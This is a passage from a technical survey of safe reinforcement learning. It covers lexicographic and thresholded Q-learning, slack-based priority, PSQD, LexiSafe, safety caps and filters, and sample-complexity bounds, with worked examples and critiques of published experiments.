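$$\Pi_i = \{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i\}$$

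If $J_1$ is the negated expected cost and $J_2$ is the return, the agent discards every policy that is less safe than the safest one available, then picks the policy with the highest return from those that remain. The order is strict when both tolerances are zero. In the earlier example with three policies, the agent picks the one that never fails, regardless of the others' returns.

No algorithm can compare every policy in a realistic problem, so Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed in 1998 to compare actions instead. Their method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, learns a Q-function for each objective and clips it at a threshold $\tau_i$. Li and Czarnecki set out the definition in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018):

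$$\hat{Q}_i(s,a) = \min(\tau_i, Q_i(s,a))$$

All values above the threshold count as equal. Suppose the first objective is the probability of avoiding a crash, its threshold is 0.99, and three actions have values of 0.999, 0.992 and 0.95. The first two are above the threshold, so reward decides between them. The third is rejected even if it earns ten times as much reward.

The Q-functions can't be learned independently. As *gTLO* (2022) points out, the standard update for one objective assumes that the next action will be the best one for that objective alone. A car would then overvalue a route that is fast only if it runs red lights. The lexicographic update therefore takes its maximum only over actions that the higher-priority objectives permit.

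Slack is an alternative to a threshold, and permits every action whose value is within a fixed distance of the best one. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a journey. A threshold requires the traveller to arrive within 30 minutes, while slack allows the journey to take up to 20% longer than the fastest one possible. Slack is easier to set if nobody knows how safe the agent can be. Li and Czarnecki switched to slack because clipping during learning introduces a bias, which is especially harmful with neural networks.

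### Why some slack is necessary

The value-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues also uses slack. In each state, it keeps the actions whose first value is within $\tau$ of the maximum, then applies the same test to the remaining actions using their second value, and so on. They describe the 1998 algorithm as the special case $\tau = 0$.

Zero slack doesn't work with learned values because they are rarely exactly equal. Two ways of braking may both be perfectly safe, but a network might estimate their risks at 0.0011 and 0.0013. With $\tau = 0$, the agent always chooses the first, regardless of reward. If $\tau$ is too large, the agent treats a real difference in risk as a tie.

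Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. They also require $\tau$ to be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions. As printed, this condition covers all pairs of actions, so a single tie would rule out every positive $\tau$, even though reward matters only when there are ties. The condition makes sense if it covers only pairs whose values differ. Even then, nobody can check it before training, and Skalse and colleagues call it quite strong.

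A further result therefore covers any positive $\tau$. In the limit, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on each of the two highest objectives. With $\tau = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 0.1. A tolerance of a tenth of a percentage point per decision can add up to ten percentage points of discounted failure probability, because the agent may use that tolerance again at every step.

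### Ranking with learning rates

Skalse and colleagues also give a policy-gradient version, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy network directly. It improves the safety objective $K_1$, records the level it reaches, and improves the reward objective $K_2$ while a Lagrange multiplier keeps $K_1$ near that level. Finishing one objective before starting the next would be correct but could be slow. The algorithm instead works on both at once, with a learning rate $\beta_1$ for safety and a rate $\beta_2$ for reward that shrinks faster. Written out for two objectives, the update is

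$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + (\beta_1 + \lambda\beta_2)\,\nabla K_1 + \beta_2\,\nabla K_2$$

Safety has $\beta_1/\beta_2 + \lambda$ times the weight of reward. This ratio is 105 when $\beta_1 = 0.01$, $\beta_2 = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 5$, and it grows without limit because $\beta_2/\beta_1$ goes to zero. The strict priority of safety over reward therefore comes from a penalty that keeps growing. The policy can still learn the task because the safety gradient fades as safety approaches its optimum.

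This version has the same convergence properties as the single-objective algorithm it extends. If that algorithm finds only a local optimum, the agent may settle on a policy that is safer than similar policies but less safe than a very different one. The convergence result for A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, is local and requires linear critics, while the result for PPO is global but requires very wide two-layer networks.

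Neither version guarantees safety during learning. The value-based theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action, so the agent will violate safety wherever the environment makes that possible.

The experiments compared the lexicographic algorithms with three constrained algorithms, with ten runs each. In a pole-balancing task where the cart had to stay in a safe region, the lexicographic algorithms were all quite safe, and the value-based one earned the most reward among the safer methods. In a grid with unsafe squares, the value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. The two policy-gradient versions earned the most reward in the grid and were about as safe as two of the constrained algorithms.

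In the third environment, a car had to cross a junction in dense traffic. Every algorithm collided about as often as a car driven at random, yet rewards still rose as the car got better at reaching its destination. If the agent hasn't found any policy that is safer than the others, it treats them all as tied and chooses by reward. Skalse and colleagues say their algorithms fail gracefully, because they improve the second objective when the first is too difficult, but that description is generous given the collision rate.

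### Where thresholded Q-learning fails

Small losses tolerated at each step can add up to a large loss overall. Suppose an agent's first objective is to reach a goal worth 1, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, and its second is to save energy. When the agent is next to the goal, entering immediately is worth 1 and waiting one step first is worth 0.9. With a slack of 0.2, both are acceptable, so the agent waits because that uses less energy. It faces the same choice at every later step and never reaches the goal, even though each decision is within the slack.

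Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate a related failure in a maze where the agent should reach a goal first and avoid bad tiles second. If the threshold equals the full reward for reaching the goal, discounting puts the value of every action except the last below it. The agent therefore takes the shortest route and ignores the tiles, even if a slightly longer route would avoid them all. Without discounting, every action from which the goal is still reachable meets the threshold, so the agent never has a reason to actually reach the goal. More generally, the Bellman equation, which lets ordinary Q-learning build a good plan from good single steps, doesn't hold for a thresholded order.

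A failure that Vamplew and colleagues had found earlier matters more when safety is the first objective. Thresholded Q-learning fails if the higher-priority objective accumulates over an episode, because a Q-function estimates only future returns. For example, if an agent may spend 5 steps in hazard zones and has already used all 5, the algorithm still accepts actions that lead to 5 more. SOOPER avoids this by adding the cost accumulated so far to its estimate of future cost. Thresholded Q-learning has worked in cases where the higher-priority objective depends only on how the episode ends, including Li and Czarnecki's driving task.

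Tercan and Prabhu's alternative changes the direction of policy updates. While the first objective is below its threshold, the update follows that objective's gradient. Once the threshold is met, the update follows the next objective's gradient, turned if necessary to within $90° - \Delta$ of the first gradient. The margin $\Delta$ is needed because at exactly 90°, the first objective would stay constant only for an infinitely small step, and a real step could lower it.

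The results are promising but inconsistent across runs. In a maze where avoiding bad tiles ranked above speed, 7 of 10 runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. When reaching the goal ranked above avoiding the tiles, 4 of 10 runs did. In one successful safety-first run, the agent learned to avoid the tiles while its speed got worse, and it became faster only afterwards. Ranking safety first in that run also made the agent learn it first, without separate phases.

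Projecting gradients doesn't by itself rank safety above reward. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) remove from the reward gradient and the safety gradient the part of each that conflicts with the other. They prove that with exact gradients and small enough steps, each update raises the return and lowers the risk. Their method compromises between two objectives of equal rank, whereas Tercan and Prabhu change only the gradient of the lower-ranked one.

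### Learning the lower task within the higher one's tolerance

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, combine order in rank with order in time. Their method, PSQD, first learns a Q-function for the higher task, $Q_1$, without any restrictions. It then sets $c(s,a)$ to 1 for actions that the higher task tolerates, meaning that $\max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le \epsilon$, and to 0 for all others. The lower task is learned only among tolerated actions, which gives the combined value

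$$Q(s,a) = \ln c(s,a) + Q_2(s,a)$$

Since $\ln 1 = 0$ and $\ln 0$ is treated as $-\infty$, a tolerated action keeps its value for the lower task and a forbidden one is never chosen. The policy picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Suppose three actions have $Q_1$ values of 0, −0.1 and −5, $Q_2$ values of 1, 2 and 10, and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The agent takes the first action with probability 27% and the second with probability 73%. It never takes the third, even though that action has the highest $Q_2$ value.

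PSQD's rule resembles the mask in SQRL, but SQRL forbids actions above a fixed level of risk, while PSQD forbids actions that are much less safe than the safest one available. A relative rule always leaves at least one action. But in a state where every action is dangerous, it still allows dangerous actions, and it doesn't indicate that the agent should have avoided that state.

PSQD learns the higher-priority task with an algorithm that rewards variety in actions, so that several acceptable actions remain for the lower-priority task. For problems with finitely many actions, Rietz and colleagues prove that learning the lower-priority task converges to the best policy that uses only those acceptable actions.

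In their navigation experiment, the agent had to reach the top of an area without hitting an arch-shaped obstacle. They first trained the agent on the two tasks separately and combined the results without further training. The agent never hit the obstacle but sometimes got stuck under the arch, because $Q_2$ had been learned as if the agent could drive straight through. They then retrained $Q_2$ on its old data alone, allowing only tolerated actions as next actions. The agent learned to go around the arch and performed about as well as a conventional path planner. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm with nine-dimensional actions avoided a forbidden volume even before retraining.

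### How retraining erases safety

A network that learns safety and then trains on reward can lose the safe behavior. Both objectives change the same weights, and nothing in the reward gradient protects the weights responsible for avoiding harm. This is an instance of catastrophic forgetting, which also occurs in language models.

In experiments by Rietz and colleagues, two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, first learned to avoid the obstacle almost perfectly. They then trained on navigation with an extra term that penalised any departure from the earlier policy, but still started to collide. So did a version of PSQD that used a penalty instead of forbidding actions. Only full PSQD, which forbids actions, had no collisions while it learned to navigate. It earned less navigation reward than some of the others because they took a short cut through the obstacle.

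PSQD retains what it learned about safety because $Q_1$ stays available as a separate function that excludes actions. The penalty versions had the same safety information but allowed reward to outweigh it. This result supports a strict rule, at least for a small problem in which the first phase produced an accurate $Q_1$. The method also depends on a suitable $\epsilon$, which is on the scale of $Q_1$ and hard to interpret. Rietz and colleagues suggest inspecting the values in important states and choosing an $\epsilon$ that excludes the undesirable actions.

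### LexiSafe: both objectives in one policy network

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from SaGui's) aims to prevent forgetting within a single policy network. It learns offline from a fixed dataset that may contain both safe and unsafe behaviour. In the first phase, the policy minimises its expected total cost. In the second, the same network maximises reward while keeping expected cost within a budget $\kappa$. In both phases the policy must stay close to the one that collected the data, because the critics' estimates are unreliable for unfamiliar actions.

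LexiSafe trains separate critics for reward and cost with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that evaluates only recorded actions. From these it calculates two advantages. $A^r(s,a)$ is how much more reward an action brings than is usual in that state, and $A^c(s,a)$ is how much more cost. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, some more strongly than others:

$$w_{\text{phase 1}} = e^{-\beta_c A^c(s,a)}, \qquad w_{\text{phase 2}} = e^{\beta_r A^r(s,a) - \lambda A^c(s,a)}$$

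The constants $\beta_c$ and $\beta_r$ control how selective the imitation is. (The signs in the published equations are inconsistent, so this version follows the description in the text.) If $\beta_r = 1$, an action with $A^r = 2$ and $A^c = 1$ has a weight of 7.4 when $\lambda = 0$, 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$ and 0.37 when $\lambda = 3$. The multiplier $\lambda$ thus protects against forgetting, because without it the second phase would strengthen high-reward actions regardless of their cost.

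LexiSafe updates $\lambda$ by the usual rule for a Lagrange multiplier, with $\kappa$ as the budget. Since an offline method can't run the new policy, LexiSafe estimates cost from batches of recorded data, or from a cost critic trained on them. As described, neither estimate depends on the current policy, so $\lambda$ could keep rising after the policy has become safe, or fall while the policy is becoming unsafe.

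The two phases are also less separate than their names suggest. In the published algorithm, every gradient step includes an update for cost and then one for reward. If $\nu_c$ and $\nu_r$ are the learning rates, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ and $\mathcal{L}_r$ the two losses, the network changes by approximately

$$-\nu_c\nabla\mathcal{L}_c - \nu_r\nabla\mathcal{L}_r$$

which is the same as one step on a weighted sum. Reversing the updates would make almost no difference. Yang and colleagues note that the phases can also run separately, but the algorithm as printed is joint optimisation. It therefore ranks safety first without learning it first.

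### What the sample bound guarantees

Yang and colleagues derive how many recorded examples the method needs for an accuracy of $\epsilon$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number is

$$N \approx \frac{T^4}{\epsilon^2}\; d\,L\; \max\{c_m^2\, C_{\text{safe}},\; r_m^2\, C_{\text{perf}}\}$$

$T = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, $d$ is the number of network parameters and $L$ is the number of layers. $c_m$ and $r_m$ are the largest possible cost and reward in one step. $C_{\text{safe}}$ and $C_{\text{perf}}$ measure how poorly the data cover the behaviour of the policy from each phase. If a policy takes some action ten times as often as that action appears in the data, its coefficient is at least 10, and the method needs at least ten times as much data as with perfect coverage.

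Halving $\epsilon$ requires four times as much data, and doubling the horizon $T$ requires 16 times as much. With the experiments' discount of 0.995, $T^4$ alone is 1.6 billion. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be loose for deep networks, so the formula is more useful for understanding trends than for deciding how much data to collect.

The bigger problem is that the guarantee doesn't establish that the policy the agent ends up using is safe. One theorem bounds the cost of the first-phase policy, and another bounds how far the second-phase policy falls short of the best return. The sample bound combines them, so it guarantees one safe policy and one high-return policy. The agent uses the second, which could have become unsafe through forgetting.

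### The comparison with LSPC-O

The main experiments use 12 simulated tasks, with five training seeds and 250 test runs per task. Yang and colleagues divide each cost by its limit, so a policy counts as safe when its average cost is below 1. The closest competitor, LSPC-O, is by four of the same six authors and uses separate models for safety and performance.

| Benchmark | Reward: LexiSafe | Reward: LSPC-O | Cost: LexiSafe | Cost: LSPC-O |
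|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (5 tasks) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (7 tasks) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Both methods stayed within the cost limit on all 12 tasks. LexiSafe earned more reward on eight of them, but most of its advantage on Bullet Safety Gym came from two tasks, AntRun and BallCircle. It also had a higher cost on 11 of the 12 tasks. On Safety Gymnasium, its average cost was more than four times the other method's, while its reward was only 0.02 higher.

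If safety only requires staying within the cost budget, LexiSafe did better than LSPC-O, because both methods were safe and LexiSafe got more reward. Under a strict order, where lower cost always comes first, LSPC-O did better on every task except DroneCircle. Yang and colleagues say that the exact cost doesn't matter below 1, which is consistent with their budget but not with their description of safety as a non-negotiable priority.

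The experiments show that the complete method can produce safe policies from recorded data. They don't include a version without the cost phase or one with $\lambda$ fixed at zero, so they don't show whether the safety comes from the cost phase, the multiplier or staying close to the data.

### Crashes before speeding, or speeding before crashes

A second version of LexiSafe handles several ranked costs. Yang and colleagues tested it in the MetaDrive driving simulator with one cost for crashes and another for speeding, ranking them in both orders. When crashes ranked first, the crash cost fell while the speeding cost stayed relatively high. The speeding cost fell next, and reward rose last. When speeding ranked first, its cost fell before the crash cost. They write that each phase begins once the previous constraint has been met. That description fits separate phases better than it fits their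 printed algorithm, which again runs every phase in every gradient step.

They also trained a single-objective version with fixed penalties, weighting speeding at 1 and crashes at 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. No setting gave a satisfactory policy, and a larger crash weight didn't reliably reduce crashes.

With a penalty weight of 5,000, the objective is almost entirely about crashes, as it is in LexiSafe's first phase, which did reduce them. The large penalty therefore probably failed because of a problem in training, not because it set the wrong priority. The imitation weights are exponentials, so multiplying a cost by 5,000 can give a handful of examples nearly all the weight. The experiment is further evidence against fixed penalties, but it doesn't compare LexiSafe with a method that learns its multiplier and has no cost phase.

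### Whether a budget is still a priority

A budget gives safety priority only until a policy meets it. Among policies within $\kappa$, LexiSafe ranks by reward alone, so it would prefer a policy that uses the whole budget over one that uses none of it and earns slightly less. This is a "good enough" lexicographic order, not a strict one. Tercan and Prabhu observe that when an agent can meet every constraint at once, the constraints' order of importance does not affect the optimal policy, and the problem is the same as a constrained MDP. The order matters when the constraints conflict, for example if a car can avoid a crash only by speeding.

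The multiplier is weaker still, because $\lambda$ is finite at any moment and a large enough reward can outweigh it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) asks which transformations of an agent's other values enforce a priority regardless of what those values are. It requires every forbidden action to end up ranked below the best permitted one. A finite penalty meets this requirement only if it exceeds anything the agent could gain.

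The required size of such a penalty can be calculated. Suppose the returns of any two policies differ by at most $R$, and their failure probabilities are either equal or differ by at least $\delta$. The safer policy's expected penalty is then lower by at least $w\delta$, and its return is lower by at most $R$, so any $w > R/\delta$ reproduces the strict order. For $R = 10$, this threshold is 1,000 when $\delta = 1\%$ and 100,000 when $\delta = 0.01\%$. If failure probabilities can be arbitrarily close together, this argument gives no finite threshold.

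MaxSafe, the method in *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), minimises the probability of a violation and then maximises return among the safest policies, instead of using a safety budget. It learns which actions to mask, and Fan and colleagues prove that this procedure converges. For larger problems, it replaces the mask with safety polarization, which gives unsafe actions such low values that the agent avoids them. Because violations are rare, it also trains more often on the examples where its safety estimates are most wrong.

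Fan and colleagues report near-maximal safety and the best balance of reward and safety on driving and control tasks. The approach suits a designer who doesn't know what level of safety is achievable, an advantage Skalse and colleagues also claim for strict orders. The disadvantage is that a tiny reduction in risk outweighs any amount of reward, so the agent should stand still if that is even slightly safer than moving.

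LexiSafe's budget avoids that kind of paralysis, which may be a better argument for it than speed. Yang and colleagues claim in their introduction that the method accelerates convergence, but their results don't compare learning speeds. They also suggest, without testing it, that constant learning rates avoid the slow convergence of Skalse and colleagues' decreasing ones. The sample bound can't show which method learns faster either, because it is an upper limit for only one method.

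### A safety cap on the task value

Rao and colleagues build the priority into the value function itself, through the cap on task value in their unified Bellman operator. If $g$ is the safety margin and $Q_{\text{safe}}$ estimates the worst future margin under the current policy, the joint value without the adversary is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, g\} + \gamma\min\{\,r + \mathbb{E}[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')],\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\,\}$$

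To give safety strict priority, the cap should limit unsafe actions but not safe ones. Margins and returns have different units, so the margin must be rescaled. If an agent can earn 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, its return can approach 100. A safe action with a margin of half a metre would be capped at 0.5, so the agent would mostly maximise its distance from danger. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by $K$. With $K = 1{,}000$, the cap for this action is 500, which never applies, while a margin of −0.1 becomes a cap of −100.

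A sufficient value is

$$K^* = \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta_\Omega}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\delta_\Omega$ is the smallest safety value that any of the safe policies has. For $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta_\Omega = 0.1$, it is 1,010. It grows without limit as $\delta_\Omega$ approaches zero, that is, as safe policies pass closer to the boundary. In practice a large $K$ can make training numerically unstable, and Rao and colleagues advise tuning it as high as training allows.

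The two values need separate timescales because they depend on each other. The safety critic updates faster because a small change in $Q$ can switch the preferred action, which can abruptly change the safety value. Skalse and colleagues also give safety the faster timescale, but they optimise a safety objective on it, whereas this critic only evaluates the policy.

The convergence theorem's proof that the agent reaches the best safe return assumes that learning brings the joint value close enough to one that produces a safe policy. From there, the idealised learning process moves it closer still, and a safe policy stays safe as learning continues. The proof doesn't show that learning gets this close from an arbitrary start.

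The experiments use JointSAC, a neural-network version that trains against an adversary trying to make the robot fail. Rao and colleagues compared it with a safety filter and three constrained algorithms in 11 simulated environments, with five training seeds and 300 test episodes per seed. These are four of the environments, with the average cost in brackets:

| Environment | JointSAC | Safety filter | SAC with a multiplier | PPO with a multiplier |
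|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 755 (0.40) | 1,074 (0.97) |
| Walker2d | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 701 (0.27) | 3,963 (0.25) |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,256 (0.15) | 2,214 (152.87) |
| Walker2d with a speed limit | 1,842 (0.01) | 547 (0.35) | 462 (0.76) | 1,583 (1.56) |

JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 in all 11 environments. The constrained algorithms sometimes earned more reward, but only with more violations, except on the inverted pendulum, where SAC with a multiplier matched JointSAC. The cost of 152.87 has a standard deviation of 341 over five seeds, which is what one very unsafe run and four nearly safe ones would produce.

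JointSAC also got more reward than the safety filter in every environment except the pendulum, where both got close to 1,000. This is some evidence for Rao and colleagues' argument against filters learned in advance. The table describes trained policies, but the researchers also tracked costs during training in four environments with speed limits, and JointSAC's costs were near zero. However, the safety proof doesn't apply to neural networks, and the method needs a well-defined margin and full knowledge of the state, which a robot with only a camera may not have.

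## Whether putting safety first slows or speeds learning

JointSAC earned more reward after training than an agent using a safety filter learned in advance. An engineer may also care how many steps the agent needs to learn its task once the safety layer exists, or how many it needs in total, including those spent learning safety. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and most papers report only one or two.

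### Counting the first phase

In a hypothetical example, an ordinary algorithm takes 1 million steps to learn each task. A safety-first method takes 0.6 million steps to learn its safety layer once, then 0.5 million steps to learn each task.

| Number of tasks | Ordinary learning (million steps) | Safety first (million steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

The safety-first method learns twice as fast as ordinary learning if only the second phase is counted. Over both phases, it needs more steps than ordinary learning for one task but fewer for two. If the first phase takes $F$ steps, the second takes $S$ steps per task and ordinary learning takes $P$ steps per task, the safety-first method needs fewer steps in total once there are more than $F/(P-S)$ tasks, which is 1.2 here. If $S$ is at least as large as $P$, it never needs fewer steps, however many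 tasks there are.

However, some steps take more resources than others. If the first phase runs in a simulator and ten simulated steps take the same resources as one step on the real robot, the 0.6 million simulated steps are equivalent to only 0.06 million real ones, and the safety-first method is already more efficient on the first task. A safety layer can also make each later step slower to compute, which a step count doesn't show.

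The evidence from earlier methods is mostly about the second phase. The speed-ups for SQRL and SaGui don't count the first phase, and Recovery RL's efficiency ratio doesn't measure learning speed.

### Why a perfect filter doesn't lower the best return

A common worry is that a filter permanently limits what the agent can achieve. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter doesn't. They start from what they call a safety-critical MDP:

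$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[\text{no violation, ever}] = 1$$

This is a constrained MDP with a budget of zero. They then define a filtered MDP, in which the filter $\phi$ is part of the environment. If the agent proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment carries out $\phi(s,a)$ and returns the reward for it. Recovery RL's relabelling creates much the same kind of environment, except that its recovery policy keeps changing.

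The theorem makes three claims about an agent that starts in the safe set and learns behind a perfect filter:

1. The agent never leaves the safe set, whatever the task policy proposes during training.
2. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best return in the filtered MDP, then running it through the same filter gives a return within $\epsilon$ of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

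The first claim follows step by step, because each filtered action leads from one safe state to another. The second holds because the filter doesn't change over time, so the filtered MDP is still an MDP. Existing convergence proofs then apply to it, as long as their other conditions hold, such as trying every action often enough.

The third depends on both parts of the definition of a perfect filter. Since the filter always outputs a safe action, the agent can execute nothing else. Since the filter leaves safe actions alone, the agent can still execute every one of them. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action:

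$$\max_{a}\left\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\right\} = \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\right\}$$

On the left, $s'$ is the state that follows $\phi(s,a)$. The two problems have the same Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so their best returns are equal. Suppose three actions are worth 3, 5 and 9, and the filter replaces the third, which is unsafe, with the first. The proposals are then worth 3, 5 and 3, and the best is 5, the value of the best safe action. A filter that also blocked the second action would lower the best value to 3.

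The theorem doesn't give a rate of learning. Suppose a state offers 100 actions, only 10 of them safe, and the filter replaces the 90 unsafe ones with the same safe fallback. An agent that explores at random executes the fallback 91% of the time and each of the other nine safe actions only 1% of the time. With a mask like SQRL's, which draws only from permitted actions, the agent would try each of the ten 10% of the time. Both agents can eventually reach the same return, but the masked one gets ten times as much data on those nine actions. An unfiltered agent would also try each of the nine 1% of the time, but it would spend 90% of its tries on unsafe actions, which might end the episode.

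The definition of a safe action is also strict, because every possible outcome has to be in the safe set. In a model with Gaussian noise, arbitrarily large disturbances are possible, so there may be no safe actions. The theorem also concerns only return, so it allows a policy that constantly triggers the filter, as long as the reward doesn't penalise the jerky motion that Rao and colleagues complain about.

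### The speed-up on Circle

Oh and colleagues tested their method on the Car robot in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the robot must reach a fixed target without hitting any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall.

They used the same kind of reachability analysis as Fisac and colleagues to learn a safety value and a fallback policy, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter checks whether the learned value is high enough. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car can come to a safe stop in that time. They trained the task policy with SAC behind one of the two filters, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five seeds. The baselines were Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and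 SAC without a filter, for which a violation ended the episode.

With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations on either task. With the value-based filter, it had some, but fewer than with either baseline. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned substantially faster than all the others and reached a higher return. On Goal, the gain was much smaller.

Oh and colleagues suggest the difference is due to where the reward leads the car. On Circle, driving faster earns more but makes hitting the wall more likely, so an unfiltered agent wastes much of its exploration on crashes. On Goal, the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter has less to prevent. This is plausible, but they don't test it. A safety layer doesn't automatically help even on Circle, where the value-based filter, built from the same learned parts, brought no comparable speed-up.

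The theorem doesn't explain the higher return. A filter only removes options, so it can't raise the best achievable return. Unfiltered SAC must have settled on a worse policy than it could have found, which suggests that the filter improved exploration.

The comparison with CPO is weaker evidence about the effect of learning safety first. CPO took much longer to converge, but it learns only from data its current policy has just collected, whereas SAC reuses old data. CPO's networks were also smaller, with 64 units per layer instead of 256.

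### What training the filter cost

The learning curves start when the task policy begins training, so they leave out the safety policy's training. Oh and colleagues report in an appendix that this took 2 million steps, which is 20 times the training budget for Goal and about 13 times the budget for Circle. Unfiltered SAC converged within 150,000 steps on Circle, so even a filter that made learning instantaneous could save no more than that on each task. It would therefore take at least 14 tasks like Circle, or at least 20 like Goal, to save as many steps as the safety policy's training used.

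The two tasks also couldn't have shared a filter, because the car's observations have 72 dimensions on Goal and 40 on Circle, and each task has its own definition of the safety margin. An engineer would need many tasks in the same surroundings to spread out the training a filter needs.

The rollout-based filter also needs simulation every time the agent acts. At up to 100 simulated steps per action, 150,000 actions on Circle could require 15 million simulated steps, which aren't included in the curves. Simulated steps may take little compute, and zero violations may well justify them, but the experiment shows a faster second phase rather than faster learning overall. The balance can be very different for another method, such as PS2-RL, whose first phase took only about 5% of the quadrotor's training time.

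In the master's thesis *Exploring Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), Fan Yang includes the earlier training phase in the step count. One of the thesis's two methods first trains a policy to reach nearby goals. An upper policy then chooses subgoals, a planner finds a route to each one that avoids known obstacles, and the first policy follows the route. On Safety Gym's box-pushing task, the learning curves start at 1 million steps to account for training the first policy. The method trained for 10 million steps, compared with 60 million for each baseline, but ended with substantially higher rewards and no violations in the final tests.

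That does save steps, but it is weak evidence for learning safety first. The first phase taught the robot how to reach a goal, while safety came mostly from the planner, which the baselines lacked. An engineer had to build the planner, and it needs information about where the obstacles are and which objects the robot may touch.

### Training a drone behind a filter

An engineer who has a model of the robot can build a safety filter that doesn't need a first phase of learning. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured how such a filter affects the speed of learning. At each step, the filter uses its model to plan 20 steps ahead and makes the smallest change to the proposed control that keeps a safe route available.

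The simulated drone, a Crazyflie quadrotor, had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. Its permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have broken the rules. The task policy trained with PPO, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to its training:

- the filter corrected every action;
- the reward fell in proportion to the squared size of the correction;
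- each episode started in a state from which the filter could find a safe route.

Agents trained with filtering and safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times sooner than an agent with none of the changes, and they needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200 out of a possible 250. Compared with the fastest baseline penalized for violations, they were 7 times and 1.8 times faster on these two measures. With all three changes, the drone broke a constraint on 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for the unmodified agent.

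The size of the gain depends on the target return. The unmodified agent's final return was about 200, so the second measure compares the agents near the end of that agent's learning, while the first compares them earlier. The advantage of filtering was apparently largest at the start and then shrank.

The advantage shrinks further when measured in computing time. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and a training step took about five times as long with all three changes. If that ratio holds throughout, training that needs a tenth of the steps would take half the time, but training that needs 40% of the steps would take twice the time. For a real drone, where each step takes time and risks damage, counting steps makes more sense than counting computing time. In a more detailed simulator, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step, because the simulation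 was slow.

Not all of the speed-up came from blocking dangerous actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the changes in different combinations and found that safe starts alone improved convergence significantly. The benefit grew as the task became more complex and harder to do safely, which is consistent with Oh and colleagues' explanation of the difference between Circle and Goal.

The effect on final performance was small. With the filter on during testing, the best agent with all three changes had a return of 214, compared with 210 for the best penalised baseline. When the agents flew without the filter, one baseline had a return of 229, but no agent stayed within the limits.

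Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained agents in a simulator and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie. The best agent had a return of 316, compared with 264 for one trained without a filter or a penalty and 312 for one trained with a penalty alone. The filter's model for these flights came from data collected while the baseline controllers flew without a filter. The learning curves don't include this data collection, which was a first phase of sorts.

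### The price of allowing no violations

Evidence that safety slows learning comes partly from theory. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' convergence bound has a term that grows as the safety limit gets stricter, but it is an upper bound, so it can't establish that learning takes longer. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) prove a lower bound, which can establish this.

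They consider a constrained MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The algorithm may ask a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state, and has to find a policy whose return is within $\epsilon$ of the best. If that policy may also miss the safety requirement by up to $\epsilon$, the number of samples needed, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

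which is the same as for an MDP with no safety requirement. If the policy must meet the requirement in full, the number is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the amount by which the safest policy exceeds the requirement.

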